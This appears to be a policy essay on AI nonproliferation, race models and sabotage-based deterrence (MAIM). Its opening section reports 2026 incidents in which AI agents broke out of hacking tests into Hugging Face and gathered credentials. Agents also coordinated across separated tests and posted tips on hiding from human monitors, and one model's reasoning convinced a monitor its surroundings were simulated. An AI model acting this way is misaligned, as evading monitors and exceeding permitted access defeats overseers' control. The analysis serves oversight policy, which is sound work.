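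Weight security comes closer, since its main tools include isolated computers and limits on network access, both of which OpenAI has strengthened since July. These tools need a different design to stop a model from breaking into other systems. A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of a large model, but the commands for a break-in are only a few lines of text and would fit under the cap.

Filters would have done more. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth. But companies can't leave these filters on during a hacking test, because the model would refuse to hack. They need a monitor that lets the model attack the simulated target and stops it when it tries to access anything else.

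| Event | Who was running the model | A rule that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on the German wiki | OpenAI, probably in internal tests | A duty to report such episodes promptly, which might have exposed the agents' habit of building message boards before July |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI, in hacking tests | Live monitoring of every such test, and a ban on resuming after a breakout until someone has explained it |
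| Four break-ins by Claude models | Anthropic, in exercises that Irregular built | A check before each test that the environment has no internet connection |
| British hacking test | The AI Security Institute | A live monitor able to halt any run that leaves its permitted targets |
| Actions on government and other websites | Anthropic, in tests and everyday work | Human approval before an agent submits a sensitive form or runs commands on someone else's server |

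These rules apply inside the laboratories of the countries that would lead a nonproliferation regime. They resemble the safety duties that governments accepted for nuclear power plants after Chernobyl more than the export rules that keep uranium from outsiders. Most of these incidents began in tests of what a model could do for an attacker, so a regime against misuse could increase the danger if it required more hacking tests without also requiring safe places to run them.

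Monitoring also has limits. Anthropic tried out a new system that reviews its models' written reasoning after the fact, but the system missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model had written so persuasively that its surroundings were simulated that the monitor accepted the claim. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught it. Nolan reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of Astra, its next major model, reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior than that of earlier models.

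The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki but would not say when. The United States largely lacks such a requirement. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require developers to report critical incidents, publish their safety arguments and undergo audits. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

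Without such laws, a company decides how closely outsiders may look. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit groups that study AI risks, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. This left out the warning signs of May and June and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. Anthropic later chose to give METR broader terms, which included an initial eight weeks, records from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews with employees who were free to share confidential information.

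### How close this came to losing control

Astral Codex Ten summarizes an argument by the economist Samuel Hammond, who distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a rogue one, which has left its developer's servers and is working to evade human control. He counts the Hugging Face break-in as misbehavior. OpenAI was able to end the break-in by stopping the test runs, and then locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. In Anthropic's incidents, the models worked alone, kept to their assigned exercise, and did not try to copy themselves or hide what they had done.

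OpenAI's incidents came closer, because the agents cooperated across tests that the company had meant to keep separate, and some stopped working on their own tasks to gather passwords and access for the group. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. The wiki messages are more troubling in this respect, because they included tips on hiding from human monitors, and agents tried to preserve their exchange while a person was deleting it. People regained control each time, but at Hugging Face this took eleven days, and for part of that time the agents had administrator access to OpenAI's own machines.

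Both companies changed their practices afterward. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

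Anthropic introduced a program that blocks attempts to leave a test environment before they take effect. It also asked outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution and to tell the model plainly what is off limits. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal tests in October. According to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026), the White House responded to the October disclosure by directing AI companies to secure their systems.

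The companies chose most of these changes themselves and can reverse them. OpenAI said that its new precautions had come at significant cost and had delayed its most advanced research. A competitor that did not take them would avoid that delay.

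## Fewer developers, and the race among those that remain

Controls on chips and model weights could keep a less careful competitor from reaching the frontier. This is the strongest indirect argument for a regime against misuse. Even if the regime set no safety standards for its signatories, fewer companies and states could build the most capable systems, so there would be fewer chances for one of them to make a fatal mistake.

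### Counting the chances

Suppose that n developers each have the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that an accident at one makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. All of them avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent with ten developers and about 10 percent with two. Removing eight developers therefore cuts the risk by about three quarters, even though the remaining two are no more careful than before. But if rivalry makes those two take fewer precautions, until each has about a 23 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk returns to 40 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the true risk at any company.

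Assuming that each developer's risk is independent probably makes exclusion look better than it is, because AI companies copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff. If all ten trained their systems in the same way, they might all fail or all succeed, depending on whether the method had a hidden flaw. In that extreme case, ten developers would be no more dangerous than one.

Developers are also unlikely to pose equal risks. Suppose nine careful developers carry a 1 percent risk each and a reckless one carries a 34 percent risk, so that the total is again about 40 percent. If the regime shuts out eight of the careful developers, the total is still about 35 percent. If it shuts out the reckless one and seven others, the total falls to 2 percent. Which developers leave therefore matters more than how many, and the American chip rules select companies by the location of their headquarters,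 which is a poor measure of care. The break-ins of 2026 happened in tests by American companies, though nobody knows what has gone unreported elsewhere.

A regime against misuse might not remove many developers. It excludes terrorists and small hostile states, which are not building frontier systems. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese companies, and an agreement between those two countries would let all of them continue. The regime would mainly keep out newcomers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent people. Several of these projects belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. Few such projects can afford a frontier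 cluster. Falling costs could eventually let more of them build a system that is hard to control, though chip controls would delay this.

### The least cautious developer

Having more developers is dangerous even if none of them wants to beat the others. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a step that affects the rest. If each member follows their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group, because their estimates of the harm differ and whoever acts is likely to have underestimated it. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so may have paid too much.

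Suppose that a new way of training AI is too dangerous to use, and that each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 19 percent with two developers and 65 percent with ten. Even if nine developers judge the danger correctly and hold back, the tenth may still go ahead by mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. Under this principle, a developer that alone considered a system safe would treat the others' restraint as evidence that it was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that history does not support such a rule, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. This objection is weaker for irreversible mistakes, because history contains only the mistakes that humanity survived.

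Having more developers can also help. Rendall and colleagues point out that if a single state finds a way to align AI systems and shares it, other states are likely to adopt it. Shutting out eight developers therefore removes eight possible sources of a solution, although some of them could continue to study safety on smaller models.

### A model of the race

The calculation with n and p does not show how competition changes p. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Each of n teams has a random capability c between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

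A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A low e can also describe a team that dislikes losing but fears disaster far more. At e = 0.1, a disaster is ten times as bad as losing.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected benefit is εse/μ. The cost comes from the cases in which the team would have won anyway, which happen 1/n of the time. In those cases, a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. A team has no reason to change its safety level when the benefit equals the cost, which gives

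s = μ / (en), or complete safety if μ is at least en.

More teams therefore mean less safety. When a team is unlikely to win, its shortcuts rarely cause the disaster, but each shortcut still improves its chances by just as much. More enmity also lowers safety, because it makes winning worth more. A higher μ raises safety, because differences in skill then decide the race and shortcuts help less.

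In the model, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if the teams know neither capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. When each knows both, the stronger team takes just enough risk to stay ahead, which is a great deal if the other is close behind.

With μ still at 2, the formula for full information also gives the following risks of disaster when enmity and the number of teams change together.

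| Enmity (e) | Ten teams | Two teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 23% |
| 1 | 82% | 42% |

At any level of enmity, two teams are safer than ten. Going from ten teams with little enmity (0.1) to two bitter enemies (1) nearly doubles the risk, from 22 to 42 percent. But if the ten were already fairly hostile (0.5), going to two bitter enemies lowers the risk from 65 to 42 percent. With these numbers, exclusion raises the risk only if enmity among the ten was below about 0.23 and then rises to the maximum.

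The rule that more teams mean more danger has one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first AI determines the whole outcome. In the model, a losing team's AI never harms anyone, so more teams add competitive pressure but no extra accidents. The calculation with n and p includes the extra accidents but not the pressure. In reality, more developers could add both.

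The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. This is partly realistic, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. But some precautions, such as checking that a test has no internet connection, cause almost no delay. Finally, the model assumes that each team chooses its safety level independently. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams that trusted one another could agree to be more careful than the teams in the model.

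### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

People who doubt that the United States and China could agree to slow down often describe their rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organization RAND, works out when that description is correct.

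In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries pay a cost c, which stands for catastrophes such as losing control of the system. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

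(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. If c is larger than this gain, the difficulty is trust. A country that trusts its rival to go slowly will want to go slowly too, but one that expects its rival to accelerate will also accelerate, because it bears c either way.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is 20, so any cost above 20 makes mutual restraint possible. If the loser gets nothing from the winner's technology, B falls to zero and the cost must exceed 25. If the winner shares enough to raise B to 60, the cost only has to exceed 10. A regime that denies followers the benefits of AI as well as the means to build it could therefore make a race harder to stop. This supports the "NPT+" idea of compensating countries that do without the technology. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared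 Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also recommends sharing the prize and making developers liable for the damage they cause.

Abraham and colleagues list several limits of their model. It has only two countries, so it can't show whether two are safer than ten. Both countries see the same risks and rewards, and the shared harm is no greater when both accelerate than when one does. In a version with many rounds, they find that restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

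*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs that people use to justify a race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of the system would be disastrous, because it could by assumption defeat the armies of great powers. Loss of control would also be more likely, since an advantage that large would probably require extremely rapid progress, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling the system. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge could use the system against their own country's democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a rational state would rather not race, provided it trusted its rival not to.

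Without that trust, a rational state may still build superintelligence. They give the example of an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence.

According to an online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a state that trusts its rival not to race should also refrain when the chance of catastrophe is above W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning with a safe system and D is the loss from a catastrophe. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 10 percent. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or higher.

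How bad it would be to lose to the rival affects how much trust a state needs, but not the threshold. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state would have to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival was holding back when the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent, but only about 45 percent sure when the chance is 20 percent. This fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections need not be perfect if both sides take the danger seriously.

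But greater danger may not slow the race if the rivals don't trust each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts everyone. The size of the disaster has no effect on whether a player waits, because a player that expects its rival to go ahead anyway cannot escape the disaster by holding back. So warnings about AI could slow a race between governments that trust each other somewhat, but do little where that trust is missing.

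### What happens when followers drop out

An industry with fewer developers might spend a larger share of its money on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: when a fixed amount of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes toward speed. Two developers can also watch each other more easily than ten can.

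Even two developers may advance their technology too far. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that earn more as their technology advances but risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop before disaster is certain, but no earlier than a monopolist would. With one set of numbers from the paper, the two firms can continue until the danger is almost twice the level at which a monopolist would stop. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until the disaster happens.

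More information makes the race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms learn whether their rival has stopped and can therefore stop together. It makes the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams learn how strong their rivals are, which tempts a leader with a close competitor to take risks. An inspection system would therefore do the most good if it could confirm that a laboratory had paused a project without revealing how good its systems were.

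The timing of exclusion may also matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a related model in which two evenly matched firms both pause without government intervention if their technology is only slightly beyond what is safe, but race if it is far beyond. Reducing the number of developers might therefore work well early on and fail later.

Unlike a regime that shuts out small countries, American export controls try to hold back the other leading power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how the size of one state's lead over another affects whether they race, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A race is most likely when the two are nearly equal, because a small shortcut could decide it. When the gap is wider, a leader that is worried enough may pause, but the follower may see a chance to catch up by cutting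 corners. Both states pause if they both fear a catastrophe enough.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a game where unsafe development let them advance faster. Players who were behind chose it more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Governments have advisers and armies and may behave differently from people in a game, but the result suggests that controls which slow a rival without stopping it could make that rival less careful.

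The controls could also convince a rival that it is in a race. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence, and that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has loosened its controls on chips such as the H200. But if American leaders keep describing a race, China may decide it has to join. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same objection to treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, where neither side's choice influences the other's.

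### Does a lead buy time for safety?

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for staying ahead. He argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by spending more time on alignment when AI systems began to improve very quickly. It could then set up an international safety regime from a strong position. He thought a treaty between evenly matched rivals would be unstable, since either could break it and rush to superintelligence.

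The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1 (complete safety). A lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is 1, but complete safety if enmity is 0.2. A lead therefore increases safety, but by much less if the leader gained it in a way that made its rival more hostile.

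A developer with a real lead would also have to choose to give up some of it for safety. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that a leading company can give up some time. But it paused only after an accident, and it could have done less. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would make safety an important goal. The Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

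The lead may also be too short to be of much use. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open model is only about three months behind. Export controls on China also don't slow down OpenAI's closest competitors, which include Anthropic and Google. If one American company used its lead to work on safety, another could overtake it, unless they agreed to slow down together or the government required them to. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would prefer a pause if their competitors paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

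Sharing safety methods could reduce the danger without excluding anyone. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. In the calculation with n and p, lowering each developer's risk from 5 to 1 percent reduces the total risk from ten developers to about 10 percent, the same reduction as removing eight of them.

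Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that races could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. A large lead would reduce the danger of losing, but could make war more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival would tolerate an American superintelligence project only if it did not understand the project's importance, did not know how far along it was, or thought it could win the race itself. A rival that thinks it can win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, but think this could change if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

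A state that feared being left behind could also sabotage its rival, short of war. In the simplest model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each sabotages the other. When Root adds shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to the model, cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible.

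## Threats of sabotage as a check on the signatories

The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* puts little pressure on the great powers' own laboratories. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence, is meant to supply that pressure. At first, it would only require rivals to watch each other closely and be able to sabotage each other's projects, without a treaty or inspectors.

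### The argument for MAIM

The argument has four steps. First, a state that builds superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it will either be able to dominate them or lose control and put everyone in danger. Second, rivals can detect such a project. Third, they can disable it. Fourth, every state knows this, so none tries.

The argument also applies to loss of control. A rival has reason to stop a project whether it would succeed or go wrong, so it doesn't have to predict which will happen. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even a country's allies would worry if it let AI systems design their own successors.

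*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why ordinary deterrence doesn't work here. In a nuclear standoff, suppose that a surprise attack succeeds with probability π and then brings a gain V. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. Attacking also has a fixed cost I. An attack pays only if V is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 10 and π is one half, the gain must exceed 120 when D is 100, and 1,020 when D is 1,000. Worse retaliation therefore makes an attack less attractive. But the loser of a race to superintelligence may be unable to retaliate, which would remove that restraint. MAIM is meant to replace it by having rivals act before the race is over.

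States threatening sabotage would escalate in steps, starting with espionage, then moving to covert interference with the targeted AI project, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough.

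Hendrycks and colleagues expect some sabotage even without a plan, and propose ways to keep it from turning into war. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate. They would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that a rival saw war as its only option. Inspections would help governments distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only serves customers. With a joint off-switch, either government could halt a project through an agreed procedure instead of attacking it.

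### How likely the argument is to hold

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, estimates how likely the main claims are. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and China does the sabotaging. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier claims being true.

| Claim | Probability | Chance that all claims so far hold |
|---|---|---|
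| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how quickly doubts about each step accumulate. They also imply about a 17 percent chance that China's sabotage succeeds and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome most likely to lead to war.

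Delaney treats whether MAIM will happen and whether it is desirable as separate questions. A long joint slowdown is worth more if researchers can use the time to make AI systems reliably safe. Someone who thinks making them safe is nearly impossible without a pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who fears nuclear winter more would not. Delay alone doesn't make a system safer, since spending six months rebuilding a damaged data center doesn't teach a developer how to control its models.

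### What a rival has to believe

A rival would take such risks only if it felt seriously threatened. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first country to reach superintelligence will necessarily dominate the others. They argue that progress may be gradual, that China could steal the leading models, and that countries could protect their nuclear weapons well enough to keep deterring an attack. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, likewise argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

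In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that no single moment would give one country absolute power, because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that fully automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Governments can't base their security on the hope that the AI companies planning to do this are wrong.

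If Mazarr is right, MAIM would do little about recklessness. Two evenly matched countries could both build systems they can't control without either gaining a lead that alarmed the other. Fear of a rival's accident doesn't depend on who is ahead, but a government might not take that danger seriously enough to risk war over it until it was too late. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

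MAIM also requires each side to know that the other is worried and prepared to act. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that countries have rarely launched preventive strikes, even when doing so made strategic sense. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. They also expect attitudes to change, as they did with nuclear deterrence, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their reply makes it plausible that governments will prepare to sabotage each other's projects, but it is less certain that a president would give the order.

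### What a rival can see

The evidence that AI projects are visible comes mostly from their size. Spies and satellites can find large data centers and track chip purchases. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that better algorithms may matter as much as hardware and leave far fewer traces. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. Rivals might also spread false information about their progress. Spying good enough to monitor a project could be good enough to steal its secrets, which would add to the tension.

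Errors in either direction could be disastrous. If China bought chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. It might also miss a new training method until it was too late. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND warned in an earlier critique, which Mazarr quotes, that such uncertainty could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. There is no comparable way to measure whether an AI system is likely to cause harm.

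The red line is also unclear. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. But AI already does some of this work, and Rendall and colleagues say that reliance on coding agents is arguably an early stage of the process. A developer could automate a little more research each month without ever crossing an obvious threshold. MIRI adds that the argument for transparency is circular, because states are supposed to use threats of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threats.

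Hendrycks and Khoja dispute that deterrence needs precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that in most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to notice and respond. If that time were too short, inspections could support earlier and safer limits.

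The power grid example is reasonable for a government that deliberately bids for dominance. It doesn't apply to accidents, because someone who attacks a power grid knows what they are doing, while a developer may not know that it has lost control of its system. OpenAI took eleven days to discover that its agents had got back onto the internet during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. AI companies often run hacking tests of this kind, so a foreign intelligence agency would have had little reason to target these particular tests for sabotage.

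Automated research could be almost as hard to spot if a company ran it in an existing data center, because from outside, chips running automated researchers might look much like chips answering customers' questions. And when companies and armies gradually hand their decisions over to AI, there is no single project to sabotage. A country worried about its rival doing this would probably be doing it too.

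### What sabotage can stop

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that leading AI projects are easy targets. Their data centers are too large and give off too much heat to build underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. Fixing all this would take much time and effort and make it harder for a company to compete.

The RAND analysts think the threat isn't credible. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MIRI expects smaller attacks to cause only delays, since developers can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged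 each other covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

AI may also make sabotage harder. Zvi Mowshowitz expects human saboteurs to achieve less as AI systems take over more of the work and error checking. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if covert methods stopped working, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without making superintelligence impossible. A state that expected attacks would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke them.

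Some forms of sabotage could make loss of control more likely. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or claim to have done so, to stop the United States from trusting them with military work. A careful developer would stop using a model that might have been sabotaged, but a developer in a hurry might deploy it anyway, despite understanding it even less than before.

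Sabotage would also have to come early, because destroying the laboratory that built a system doesn't remove copies that have already spread. A system confined to known machines would be easier to stop, but even its own government might struggle. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Officials might not know where the system was running, and they might have to go to court if a company refused to act voluntarily. Cutting grid power might not stop the system either, since data centers in two recent cases kept running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid.

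A joint off-switch would have to overcome these problems as well as the rivals' distrust. If the US government can't quickly shut down a data center on its own territory, it can't credibly promise China that it will. The off-switch would need to be part of the data center's design, and the legal authority to use it would need to be settled in advance. Each side would also want proof that the other couldn't use it to disrupt harmless work.

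### Whether the threat changes anyone's mind

Even reliable sabotage might not deter a determined state. The RAND critique observes that a country loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs 10 units and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage stops it with probability q, its expected value is

100(1 − q) − 10.

The project's expected payoff is still positive unless q, the chance that sabotage works, is above 90 percent. If sabotage works only half the time, the rival can deter the project only by adding a punishment worth more than 80 units whenever it stops the project. MIRI therefore expects MAIM to shift from sabotaging AI projects toward attacks on other targets, which are more likely to start a war.

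Attacking a nuclear power is dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that the risk of nuclear war was worse than the risk of American domination. Rendall and colleagues also warn that after a covert cyberattack, a country might enter a crisis without knowing that its systems were compromised, so both sides might go to war expecting to win.

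Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. In their view, a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and threatening to sabotage it is self-defense. They also reject comparisons with nuclear deterrence, because they say MAIM depends on preventing a threat, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program, and needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out an attack.

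MAIM's proponents are right that refusing to adopt it wouldn't make the race safe. But some of the danger comes from their proposals, under which states would prepare to attack each other and leave their own data centers vulnerable. The comparison with Iran also leaves out that Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

Their best argument is that states could reserve the harshest threats for especially risky ways of building superintelligence, such as letting AI systems design their successors with little human supervision. A government that insisted on continuing would then have a reason to choose a safer method. This could reduce the risk of losing control even if MAIM failed to stop the race. It would work only if rivals could tell the methods apart and left the safer ones alone, and if the government knew what its own companies were doing.

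### Why deterrence needs nonproliferation

Deterrence depends on dangerous AI staying with a few states that respond to threats. A terrorist group may not care whether someone retaliates, and a small company may have no data center large enough for a rival to notice. Nonproliferation is supposed to keep both from getting the most advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise argues that general restraint makes sense only if few actors have reached the most advanced level.

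More states would also mean more chances for mistakes. Suppose that each state has a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly concluding that a particular rival is bidding for dominance, and that these mistakes are independent. Two states watching each other have about a 33 percent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. With five states, each watching the other four, the chance is about 98 percent. Each false alarm creates an opportunity for an attack, though it needn't lead to one.

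Chip controls and deterrence, the two halves of the plan, both work best when dangerous AI requires huge, visible clusters. As training gets cheaper, more groups can afford it, and their projects become harder to find and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to gain some years to build an inspection system, so it could still be useful if states negotiated that system in the meantime.

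Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with weight security. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts stealing a rival's model as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two competitors. But such a theft would defeat the purpose of weight security, and could leave the model with less careful people.

### Resilience or an earlier limit

Some of MAIM's critics would rather make states more resilient. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while each watches the other closely and avoids falling far behind. Both would prepare for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that cause harm on their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the American AI industry more resilient without disrupting technological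 progress.

This could lower the risk of war, but it removes the threat that was supposed to restrain the signatories. Mazarr's plan includes work on alignment and control but gives rivals no way to insist on it. He also recommends hiding, dispersing and fortifying parts of the AI industry to protect them from attack. These precautions could make it harder for a government to find and shut down an AI system that had escaped control.

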